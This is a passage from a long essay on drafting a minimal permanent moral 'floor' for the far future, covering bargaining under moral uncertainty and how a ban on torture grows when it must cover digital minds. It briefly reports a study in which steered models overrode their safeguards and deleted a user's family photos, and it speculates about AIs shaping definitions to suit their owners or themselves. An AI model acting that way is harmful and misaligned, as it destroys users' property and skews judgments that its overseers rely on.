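Bargaining gives a different result. In the version Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, a lottery settles the matter if the delegates can't agree. Each theory's chance of winning equals its probability, and the winning theory's delegates choose their favourite option. The lottery is worth 8.5 points on average to the total utilitarians, 7 to the person-affecting delegates and 4 to the suffering-focused ones. All three groups do better with the living-people clause than with the lottery, by 0.5, 3 and 2 points respectively.

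Several deals might beat the lottery, so the delegates need a rule for choosing among them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a weighted form of John Nash's bargaining solution. It raises each theory's gain to the power of that theory's probability, multiplies the results, and picks the deal with the largest product. For the living-people clause the product is 0.5^0.4 × 3^0.5 × 2^0.1, or about 1.41, and no mixture of the three options does better. Multiplying one theory's scores by 100 multiplies every product by the same amount, so the choice doesn't change.

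The bargain can still fail if one side has a strong fallback position. In practice, if drafters fail to agree on a clause, there will be no clause. The suffering-focused delegates value that outcome at 10, so they would refuse every deal and block the other two theories, even though their own has only a 10 per cent probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks and find none uniquely compelling.

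They also find that the result depends on whether the delegates settle questions separately or together. In their example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on preventing extinction. She is equally torn between utilitarianism, which makes the spending decision much more important, and common-sense morality, which makes the killing decision much more important. Under their method, she should toss a coin for each decision if she treats them separately. If she treats them together, she should refuse to kill and spend the money on preventing extinction, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories. The drafters of a floor should therefore negotiate it as a package. Libertarians might, for example, accept the minimum share in return for tight limits on inspectors.

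Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness, partly because of this dependence on how people divide their decisions. Letting one theory dominate may also be a less serious flaw than it seems. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any method for handling uncertainty must be reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid, or inconsistent. Their parliament is inconsistent in this sense, since it can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. For a permanent clause, though, recklessness seems the worst of these faults, because nobody could easily undo a choice that rested on one very improbable theory.

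### Trade between people who disagree

Real people with different values can bargain too, by trading resources. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse analyse when this would lead to a good future. They doubt that most people will come to agree about what is best and act on it. But if even a small minority finds the right values, it might get much of what it wants through trade. For example, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, those who do care can pay them to do so. Superintelligent advisers could find such deals, and AI could make the contracts binding.

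Some outcomes satisfy rival moral views at once. For example, a group that values only bliss and a group that values mainly wisdom could create people who are both blissful and wise. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests that a deal may also be possible between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who want radically different successors.

Trade works less well between groups that value every additional galaxy as much as the last and want to use it in different ways. Forethought's example is two people who both care about worship but have different gods. Each could make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other. Many selfish or ideological people might also want unlimited resources. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand has altruistic aims, altruists might still be only one in a hundred of those who want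 unlimited resources. If the right values call for unlimited resources, trade may not bring the people who hold them much more than the share they started with.

Threats could do more damage than a failure to trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over his resources. If he gives in, he can't spend those resources on his own aims, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show that she means it. In the vote on survival, a credible threat to torture people if the talks failed would make that outcome so terrible for the suffering-focused delegates that they would accept even the species clause, their least favourite option.

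A few threats can ruin a future if bad things weigh more than good ones. If 1 per cent of resources went to carrying out threats, and each unit of agony cancelled 100 units of happiness, the harm would slightly exceed all the good that the other 99 per cent produced. Forethought concludes that preventing threats deserves much effort, even if it requires some sacrifice. But it doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented them, or that such a system would be stable.

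A ban on extreme suffering would remove one of the most effective threats, provided that the enforcer could stop people from carrying out the threat. This gives total utilitarians a stronger reason to support the ban, because it protects their resources from extortion as well as protecting victims. The cap on power also helps trade, because if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the right values.

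Other clauses could prevent good trades. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority might ban the best things. It compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelics, which might be a ban on the best experiences money can buy if pleasure is all that matters. A floor that prohibits whatever most people find strange could also rule out the best things.

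### When everyone is wrong together

Agreement between theories can give false confidence. If seven theories each had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about a clause, and their errors were independent, the chance that all seven were wrong would be about one in 78,000. If they all shared the same source of error, that chance would be 20 per cent. The capabilities approach supports all six clauses in the table, but this may only be because the people who drew up the two lists had similar educations. A tradition that punishes people for leaving the faith would have objected to the right to leave.

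Forethought gives several reasons to expect shared mistakes. People have strong incentives to agree with their neighbours. For example, in 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Nobody has done much moral reflection yet, so people may agree only because they started with similar views and have not moved far from them. Much present agreement also concerns means such as health and wealth, and once everybody has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for.

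Some agreements between moral theories are less fragile than others. People value wealth for what they can do with it, so agreement about how to divide it might disappear when their aims diverge. Agreement that torture is wrong should last longer, because utilitarians, Kantians and Catholics condemn it for different reasons. If one of those reasons turned out to be mistaken, the others might still hold.

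The reply is incomplete, because all of these people could be wrong about which minds can suffer. It also doesn't defend every clause that sounds modest. If philosophers in Athens in 350 BC had compared their theories, most would have accepted a permanent guarantee of property, which would have included slaves. A ban on torture that covered everyone would have protected the slaves from some of their owners' cruelty, whatever the philosophers thought of slavery.

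## How does a short clause grow when it is made precise?

An Athenian decree protected citizens from torture, but the courts generally accepted a slave's evidence only if the slave had given it under torture. An Athenian could have voted for the words "no torture" and still had a slave tortured, without feeling any contradiction.

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the political theorist Michael Walzer explains how people can agree on such words. On television in 1989, he saw protesters marching in Prague with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice", and he knew at once what they meant. They wanted the government to stop lying and to stop arresting people arbitrarily. He could have marched with them without sharing their views on, say, how to pay for health care. Walzer calls the morality he shared with them thin and the fuller views that each society holds thick.

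Walzer thinks every society's morality is thick from the beginning, rather than built up from a few thin principles that all humanity started with. The thin part is only what strangers recognise in one another's moralities at moments like the Prague march. If he is right, "no torture" is where many detailed views overlap. Any detail the drafters add would then come from some of those views and contradict others, so a clause could lose supporters as it grows.

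The drafters can't avoid adding details, for a reason that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. A dictionary won't help, because whoever wrote the rule never decided how much quiet to give up for children's fun. Hart thought all general words have clear cases and doubtful ones, since nobody can foresee every situation or know in advance what they would want in it. Digital minds are a doubtful case for a ban on torture.

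Even when the victims are human, some cases are doubtful. The European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment in 15 words. In 1971, British interrogators in Northern Ireland hooded suspects, stood them against walls for hours, played loud noise at them and deprived them of sleep and food. The European Commission of Human Rights called this torture. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights, applying the same words to the same interrogations, called it inhuman and degrading but not torture. In 1999 the court said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had once called only inhuman and degrading.

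### Adapting the UN definition

The UN Convention against Torture (1984) uses about 130 words to define torture. Most elements of that definition are hard to apply when the victim might be a digital mind.

| Element of the UN definition | Trouble with digital minds | Effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| The pain is severe | Nobody has a scale for unfamiliar minds | The ban would cover every discomfort, so this element has to stay |
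| The torturer inflicts it intentionally | A simulation could create suffering by accident | The ban covers carelessness too |
| The torturer has a purpose, such as getting a confession | An owner can read a mind's memories directly, and may hurt it for fun | The ban covers pointless cruelty |
| A public official takes part or consents | The mind may never meet any authority except its owner | The ban covers homes and companies |
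| Pain from lawful punishment does not count | A colony could call anything a punishment | The ban limits criminal law |

Dropping the requirement that an official be involved favours theories that start from what happens to the victim. People who regard torture mainly as an abuse of state power would say that private cruelty is a different crime. Dropping the requirement of intention favours utilitarianism, since Kantian and Catholic ethics both distinguish what a person intends from what she foresees. A ban on carelessly causing suffering is a compromise, because it excuses people who could not have known they would cause it.

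Dropping the purpose requirement from a definition of torture would make some acts of self-defence count as torture. A woman who breaks an attacker's arm deliberately causes severe pain, but the UN definition excludes her because she isn't trying to punish or intimidate anyone or make him confess. To exclude her without that requirement, the drafters would have to add an exemption for self-defence and say how much force it allows. Nearly everyone would insist on the exemption, though strict pacifists would reject it.

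### Which beings count

The UN definition protects "a person". In September 2026, a GitHub user published an "AI torture chamber", in which visitors could talk to small open models while a signal pushed the models towards the language of pain. *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the method to a study of how language models represent harm to themselves. *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models* (Lake, 2026) reports that, with the signal turned up, the models in that study overrode their safeguards and deleted a user's family photos. The study does not claim that the models consciously feel pain, but one of its authors, Cameron Berg, condemned the chamber as "gratuitously cruel" and "corrupting".

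Utilitarians would ban the chamber only if the models might feel something. Kant believed that we have duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it hardens people towards one another. The word "corrupting" suggests a similar worry, which many virtue ethicists would share. On that view, a floor could ban the chamber even if nobody in it could be hurt, but the same reasoning might also justify banning violent video games. If the drafters instead side with the utilitarians and protect any being with at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to feel, somebody has to estimate that chance for every kind of mind.

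That threshold would certainly include many animals. *Probability of s-risk*, a forum post about the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, estimates that our galaxy has at least ten billion star systems that people could settle. The sunlight around one Sun-like star could feed about 10²⁰ humans, ten billion times today's population. If a single colony used that energy to create wildlife, it might cause vastly more suffering than Earth has ever seen, because many wild animals starve or are eaten. A ban that covered such colonists, who might think of themselves as conservationists, would please people who focus on reducing suffering and appal many environmentalists, who value wild nature for its own sake.

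The *Transhumanist Bill of Rights* grew partly because later versions tried to specify who has the rights. Its first version had six articles, according to Fuller (2016), in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*. Zoltan Istvan, a candidate for US president, took it to the Capitol in December 2015. His website now describes it as a crowdsourced document in its third version, which is much longer. To help define who has the rights, the preamble to that version lists several kinds of entity and adds a scale of information processing that starts with rocks. Contributors also lengthened the document by adding new demands.

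### What makes an experience bad

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but don't mind it. They suffer if suffering means a painful sensation, but not if it means an experience that someone wants to stop. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, care about how the experience feels, while desire theorists care about what the person wants. A designer could get around the desire definition by building a mind that feels agony but doesn't want it to end, so suppose the drafters choose the hedonist definition and ban experiences that feel bad.

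They would then lose the support of people who think some treatment is wrong however it feels. The Change.org petition *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions. Set Ethical Standards*, which responds to the torture chamber, asks for standards on humiliation and "forced pleasure states" as well as torture. A Kantian would object to forced pleasure because it treats the mind as a thing to adjust, while a hedonist would have no objection to it as such. The petition would allow such manipulation where there is "justification and oversight", so somebody would also have to decide what justifies it and who oversees it.

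### How much, for how long

Suppose the drafters rate pain from 0 to 10 and multiply intensity by hours. A week-long headache rated 1 then scores 168, while ten minutes of the worst possible pain scores less than 2. Total utilitarians could accept that the headache is a hundred times worse if the scale measures how bad each moment is, but most other people would conclude that the method is wrong.

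Many suffering-focused people think that no quantity of mild pain adds up to agony, so they would prefer a limit on intensity, such as 8. But that would permit a thousand years at 7.9, so the drafters might also forbid anything above 4 that lasts more than a day. The day has to be measured in the victim's own time, since a fast digital mind might live through a day in a minute or two of clock time.

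An owner could still keep a mind at 7 for 23 hours, restore it from a backup made beforehand, and repeat this forever. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover the combined suffering of all versions of a mind. That is natural for a total utilitarian, but harder to justify for someone who compares complaints one individual at a time.

### Consent and the good life

Libertarians would exempt pain that the sufferer has agreed to. Suppose a woman accepts $1 million to let a copy of her spend an hour in agony for a medical experiment. The copy wakes up, remembers signing the contract, and begs to be let off. A strict libertarian might hold the copy to the contract, while a Kantian might say that nobody could validly sign it. The drafters could choose a more moderate liberal position, which exempts pain only if the being that suffers has itself agreed, was not designed to agree, and can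 stop the experience at any time.

Pain can also be part of a life worth having. Grief is an example, and so perhaps is the struggle to master something difficult. Exempting every pain in a life that is good overall would be dangerous, since an owner could torture a mind for a year and make up for it with a century of bliss. Total utilitarians might accept that trade, but suffering-focused people would want no exemption at all. A perfectionist, who values achievement and deep relationships for their own sake, would exempt only pain that is inseparable from such goods. If the drafters agree with the perfectionist, they end up with something like this:

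> Except in proportionate self-defence, nobody may deliberately or carelessly cause suffering in any being that has at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to feel. Suffering means any experience that feels bad to the being. The ban applies when the suffering reaches 8 on a 10-point scale, or stays above 4 for more than a day of the being's own time. The ban does not apply if the being freely agreed, was not designed to agree, and can end the experience at any moment. It also does not apply if the experience is an inseparable part of something that makes the being's life much better.

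The two-word clause "no torture" has grown to more than a hundred words, and the backup trick still works. "Proportionate", "carelessly", "freely" and "inseparable" all have doubtful cases, and nobody has built the 10-point scale. The drafters have also made nine choices, counting the five elements of the UN definition. With only two options for each choice, they could have written 512 different bans, and supporters of any of them could call it "no torture".

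### Leaving the meaning to AI

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project avoids most of this drafting by leaving superintelligence to work out the exact bounds of torture. A side note in its supplement on space governance, which it files under "Speculative Analysis", lists some of the problems, such as what exactly a negative experience is and whether an experience should be viewed more favourably if a strongly positive life requires it. One reader noticed that this wording might just about excuse an AI that created suffering minds to make better predictions.

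Another reader, who had asked why an AI able to define torture should stop there, also objected that the plan never explains how its AIs became good at philosophy and seemed to rely on the skill coming automatically with superintelligence. Someone replying for the project agreed that making AIs philosophically competent might be very difficult and not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. In the scenario, many people have access to roughly human-level AIs for years, and the hope is that they will make progress in that time.

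Extra years would certainly help people collect arguments and test them on hard cases, but would help less with recognising the right answer. Engineers discover a mistake when a bridge falls down, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but a mistake about which minds suffer might never have a visible consequence. If companies train AIs to give answers that people approve of, the AIs may learn to propose definitions that suit their owners, including ones that leave out most AIs. An AI with interests of its own might prefer a definition that includes them.

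One precaution would be to put the same case to AIs that different teams built in different ways, and publish their reasons. Disagreement among the AIs would identify the doubtful cases, though agreement might only reflect shared training. But even a philosophically brilliant AI would have to choose between theories or find a way to combine them, and whoever decided how it did so would settle much of the clause's meaning.

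### Three ways to stop the growth

Drafters can keep the clause short by drawing a bright line, by stating a broad standard and appointing an interpreter, or by listing a few clear violations and permitting everything else.

| Method | Example | What it gets wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | No being may feel pain above 8 | It allows 7.9 forever and bans some natural childbirth | The drafters, and whoever calibrates the scale |
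| Broad standard | Nobody may treat any being cruelly | People may not know in advance what is legal | The interpreter |
| List of violations | Nobody may simulate burning or drowning for an emulated human who has not agreed | New kinds of cruelty are legal | The drafters for what is on the list, and owners for the rest |

Laws use both rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. This would favour a rule for a clause that covers billions of star systems. But Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), expect machines to turn a broad standard into a precise instruction for each situation, as a car might display the safe speed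 for a particular bend in the rain. An owner could then check whether a program was cruel before running it. Standards would become predictable and easy to apply, but the interpreter would have nearly all the power.

A standard also keeps growing through rulings, even when its text stays the same. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) examines how American law would apply if some future AI had a right to continued existence. It finds that governments could still require an off-switch for almost every safety-relevant scenario. The suspension would have to be reversible, which means storing the AI's weights and state, and it would be subject to periodic or continual safety review, perhaps by another AI. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. These conditions are sensible, but none of them appears in the phrase "right to continued existence".

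Interpreters may also stretch a standard to solve another problem. Under one property scheme, people might claim extra space resources by raising many loyal offspring. In the discussion of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the essay's writer suggested closing this loophole by applying the universal rights to upbringing.

The AI Futures Project's treaty leaves nations to decide case by case what AI training is unsafe. Defending this loose approach in a reply to a critic, the Project says that its team debated how much structure to impose, and that muddling through would still be a significant improvement. That may be reasonable for training methods, which change every year and whose regulators can learn from their mistakes. It is riskier for a permanent ban, because whoever interprets the ban badly could also be permanent.

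Lists give an interpreter the least room, but people design around them. British law used to ban drugs mainly by naming them or their chemical families, so dealers altered a molecule slightly and sold the new version as a "legal high". In 2016 Parliament banned the supply of almost anything psychoactive. It then had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and ordinary food, and the government's advisers had to work out whether the law covered the party drug poppers. Someone who wanted to hurt digital minds could get around a list of banned experiences even more easily, because an experience would be easier to alter than a molecule.

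The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a standard with a list. It bans any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, and separately lists the chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. Its members added Novichok agents to the list after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, although using them as weapons was already illegal.

A torture clause could have the same structure. Inspectors would search computers only for violations that the drafters had listed. A court could also hear complaints about any other extreme cruelty, and its judges would decide the doubtful cases and have to publish their reasons. This would work well for an emulated human whose owner had invented a new torment, if she could reach the court. A mind that could not complain would have no protection from an unlisted cruelty until somebody thought to add it to the list.

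## How much value would a minimal floor give up?

Each detail that drafters add to a ban on torture, or to any other clause, protects somebody but could also outlaw something good. A floor therefore gives up some value even if it works as intended.

Shares for people alive now set aside resources that others might use better. The loss is small if humans get only the 0.01 per cent that Bostrom and Shulman's compromise reserves for them, and the owners still benefit from their shares. Enforcement uses energy and computing power, and takes away some privacy. Delay puts some galaxies out of reach. Drafters also forbid some good futures on purpose. For example, a species clause stops everyone from becoming digital, and a cap on power excludes even a wise and kind dictator. Mistakes may rule out other good futures. An enforcer that misread the ban on suffering, for instance, might stop people from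 creating a strange new kind of mind that would have had an excellent life.

Switching off the enforcers once galaxies lose contact would spare most people the surveillance, but it would not recover the energy the enforcers had already used. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that in 500 billion years, when the universe will be much colder, computers might do a trillion times as much with the same energy. If enforcers had used 1 per cent of a galaxy's energy by then, its inhabitants would have 1 per cent less for that later computing.

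### The price of waiting

The loss from delay is the easiest to estimate. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, some galaxies move beyond the reach of anything leaving Earth each year, including light. Ord calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that we lose about three a year. The yearly loss is about one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Waiting 10,000 years for a long reflection would lose about 0.0002 per cent. A million years would lose 0.02 per cent, 100 million years 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of surviving until launch by even one part in five billion.

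Waiting also loses the energy that stars radiate in the meantime. Ord thinks this loss would hardly matter to a civilisation that could get energy from matter in other ways. Stars give off less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy.

These estimates assume the standard model of cosmology and leave out aliens, who might claim some galaxies first. If expanding civilisations started about a billion light-years apart and travelled at nearly the speed of light, each year of delay would lose about one part in 300 million. Even then, a delay of 10,000 years would lose only 0.003 per cent.

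Slowing ships down would lose far more value than launching them later. The volume that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so a rule that reduced their top speed by 1 per cent would lose about 3 per cent of that volume, as much as delaying their launch by 150 million years. If drafters used a speed limit to prevent the wasteful races for territory that worry Forethought, they could easily lose more than they saved.

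Delaying AI itself would harm people alive now. A floor that only held back starships would still let doctors use AI immediately, but negotiating a floor before anyone built superintelligence might mean delaying AI for years. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that if AI came a decade later, nearly a billion people would die of diseases and ageing that it might have cured. At the current rate of about 60 million deaths a year, the total would be nearer 600 million. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. If AI would prevent every death and only people alive now count, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Counting future generations would make the required cut much smaller, but Barnett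 doubts that anyone can predict how a delay would affect them.

### A break-even sum

Suppose there is a probability *q* of losing everything without a floor, and a lower probability *r* with one. If a future that escapes this disaster is worth *V* on average, the expected value without a floor is (1 − *q*)*V*. A floor that gives up a fraction *c* of that value makes it (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)*V*. The two are equal when

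*c* = (*q* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

If a floor halves a 10 per cent risk, it can give up at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, of the future's value and still be worth having.

Suppose, for illustration, that shares reduce the future's value by 0.01 per cent and enforcement reduces it by 1 per cent. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a mistaken clause bars 40 per cent of that value, an average loss of 2 per cent. The total loss is about 3 per cent, so this floor is worth having. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

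| Inputs | Cost of the floor | Most it could be worth | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample figures | 3.0% | 5.3% | Yes |
| Enforcement costs 4% | 5.9% | 5.3% | No |
| The chance of a mistaken clause is 15% | 6.9% | 5.3% | No |
| The mistaken clause bars 95% of value | 5.7% | 5.3% | No |
| The floor halves a 2% risk | 3.0% | 1.0% | No |
| The floor halves a 30% risk | 3.0% | 17.6% | Yes |

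The size of the shares hardly affects the result, since shares ten times as large would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result depends much more on how well the floor works. If the floor gives up 3 per cent of the value, it has to reduce a 10 per cent risk to about 7.2 per cent to break even.

The formula also assumes that nothing of value survives a catastrophe. Barnett disagrees in the case of AI. He thinks AIs that killed everyone would commit a terrible crime against eight billion people, but would probably go on to build their own civilisation. If that civilisation were worth half as much as ours would have been, the limit of 5.3 per cent would fall to 2.6 per cent, and the sample floor would no longer be worth having.

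### How rare are the best futures?

The 40 per cent is the hardest input to defend, because it depends on how value is distributed among possible futures. If most futures are nearly as good as the best, a mistaken clause does little harm, since people can still reach another good future. But if nearly all the value lies in a few rare futures, one mistaken clause could rule out all of them.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best futures are rare. They count a future as half as valuable as the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live at peace, on Earth or beyond, and do almost anything they like as long as it harms nobody.

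Many people would think this world close to perfect, but it could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never noticed. They might own digital minds whose lives were tolerable but could have been splendid. They might devote most of their resources to blissful machines when knowledge and friendship matter more, or the other way round. They might also stay in one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies with happy people.

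Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. One future in a thousand has a value of 0.48 or more.

In this model, a mistaken clause that held one factor at 0.05 would cut the average value of the future by nine-tenths, however well everything else went. A guarantee that kept one factor above 0.5 would raise that factor's average from 0.5 to 0.75, and so raise the average value of the future by half. Two such guarantees would more than double that value, but the mistaken clause would still outweigh both.

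### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts few futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts many. They argue that most plausible views are fussy. Total utilitarianism is fussy about scale, because it assigns value roughly in proportion to resources. On this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

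A total utilitarian must also put those resources to the best use, which may be far better than ordinary uses. In a survey the essay cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds designed for happiness might have experiences far better than either.

Other views put an upper limit on value, so that once a civilisation is large and happy enough, adding more people or more happiness makes little difference. How easy such a view is to satisfy depends on how it counts suffering. Suppose that one star system of happy people gets halfway to the limit, and that the view adds up good things and bad things separately before combining them. In a civilisation of 10²² stars, a single star system full of misery would then cancel at least half of everything the rest could achieve.

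A view can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this version is probably easygoing, but they find it implausible. On this view, if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced a larger number of happy galaxies, adding one happy star system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

The table shows how these views would judge a floor.

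| View of value | Spending 1% of resources on enforcement | Wrongly banning the best use of resources | Preventing extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value rises in proportion to resources | Loses about 1% | Could lose nearly everything | Gains in proportion to the suffering prevented |
| Value has a low limit, with good and bad counted separately | Loses almost nothing | Loses little, because quantity can make up for quality | May be essential, even if only one star system is cruel |
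| Value has a low limit, with bad subtracted from good first | Loses almost nothing | Loses little | Gains little, unless suffering is very common |

Fussiness can therefore be an argument for a floor as well as against one. For example, someone who thinks cruelty in a single star system can ruin the future has a strong reason to want a permanent ban on torture.

### Replies to *No Easy Eutopia*

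Goldstein and Salib think that writers who describe a narrow path to a good future pay too little attention to the institutions that could keep society on it. They strongly prefer futures with far more people, who are also far richer, to the common-sense utopia, but they would rely on markets and elections to find such futures. This is a good reply for problems that people notice and complain about, but it is weaker against the flaws that worry Moorhouse and MacAskill, because citizens have no reason to vote against a flaw they cannot see.

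Rare futures may also be quite likely if people aim for them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them, as Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves point out. This suggests that the most damaging mistake would be a clause that stopped people from looking for better futures, and that protecting free debate might be worth much more than the value it gives up.

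A participant in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* objected to the essay's picture of eutopia as a small island that a ship is trying to reach. He preferred to improve the ship, so that society reliably moves towards better waters even if it never finds the island. Moorhouse hoped that the two approaches would recommend similar actions. He also warned against treating a low score as a bleak future, because a world that achieved only a hundred-thousandth of what was possible could still be wildly better than ours.

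In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses simple figures to compare surviving with doing well afterwards. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future will on average be worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would then do as much good as raising that average to 12.5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a floor that removed all the risk but lowered the average to 8 per cent would leave the expected value of the future unchanged.

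*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that caring only about existential catastrophes would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum version of the argument, replies that most lock-ins that matter would leave less than 10 per cent of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would be existential catastrophes. If so, drafters should include the chance of a mistaken clause in the remaining risk, *r*. If a floor cut other risks from 10 to 5 per cent but had a 5 per cent chance of containing such a mistake, the total risk would still be 9.75 per cent.

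### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures would be worse than no future at all. If the catastrophe is *b* times as bad as a good future is good, the largest share of a good future's value that a floor can give up and still be worthwhile becomes (1 + *b*)(*q* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). MacAskill estimates, after allowing for uncertainty between moral theories, that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness. If the catastrophe contained as much suffering as a good future would contain happiness, it would be worth giving up between 26 and 58 per cent of the good future's value to halve a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.

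More extreme estimates can justify giving up almost any amount of value. *No Easy Eutopia* considers a view on which the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. On that view, reducing the chance of the worst future from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000 would be worth giving up everything good.

But an enforcer can also cause the worst outcomes. Suppose a floor gives up 3 per cent of the future's value and cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, but its enforcer might become a tyrant and create a future ten times as bad as a good one is good. About a one in 500 chance of that would cancel the benefit. Anyone who wants a floor mainly to prevent terrible suffering should therefore be especially strict about who enforces it.

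Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The table scores both plans with the essay's illustrative values, where 1 is the best feasible future and 0 is extinction. The scores assume that the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

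| View | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on value | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

A floor is more like the cautious plan, so it looks best to people who think a common-sense utopia would be nearly ideal, or who fear the worst futures most. To someone who thinks value has no limit, it could seem to give up a great deal of value. According to the essay, a person unsure which view is right could favour either plan, depending on how she compares the views' scales of value.

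### Should a floor aim at a threshold?

MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib test this threshold with an example in which a small group with good morals could end democracy and rule indefinitely. The group's plan has a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce one worth 45 per cent. If a failed attempt leaves nothing of value, the plan's expected value is only 10 per cent of the maximum, but it is the only option that could reach the threshold.

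Goldstein and Salib would keep democracy even if it were worth only 15 per cent. A drafter who cared only about reaching the threshold would remove the cap on power and let the group try. If the threshold were lowered to 45 per cent, the same drafter would have to choose democracy, although neither plan had changed. This is a good reason not to design a floor around a threshold.

In the discussion thread, Moorhouse says that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is only a rough way to find actions with high expected value. He does not defend aiming at a threshold regardless of the value lost. *No Easy Eutopia* also says that moving from 10 to 20 per cent of the best feasible value is worth as much as moving from 45 to 55 per cent.

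Maximizing expected value can also mean taking reckless gambles. If value rises in proportion to resources, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, has over 100,000 times the expected value of a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Drafters who followed this reasoning would give up every protection in the floor to take the gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that an option can have higher expected value and still be wrong to choose, for example because it involves huge risks to other people's lives.

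It seems reasonable to use expected value to decide how much to spend on enforcement or how long to wait, but not to decide whether someone may be tortured or overpowered. In Goldstein and Salib's example, expected value and a cap on power both favour democracy. They would conflict if the group seeking power had a 95 per cent chance of success, because its plan would then be worth 47.5 per cent of the maximum, 2.5 percentage points more than democracy. The cap would still forbid the attempt. Drafters might accept that loss, since the 95 per cent estimate would probably come from the people planning to take power.
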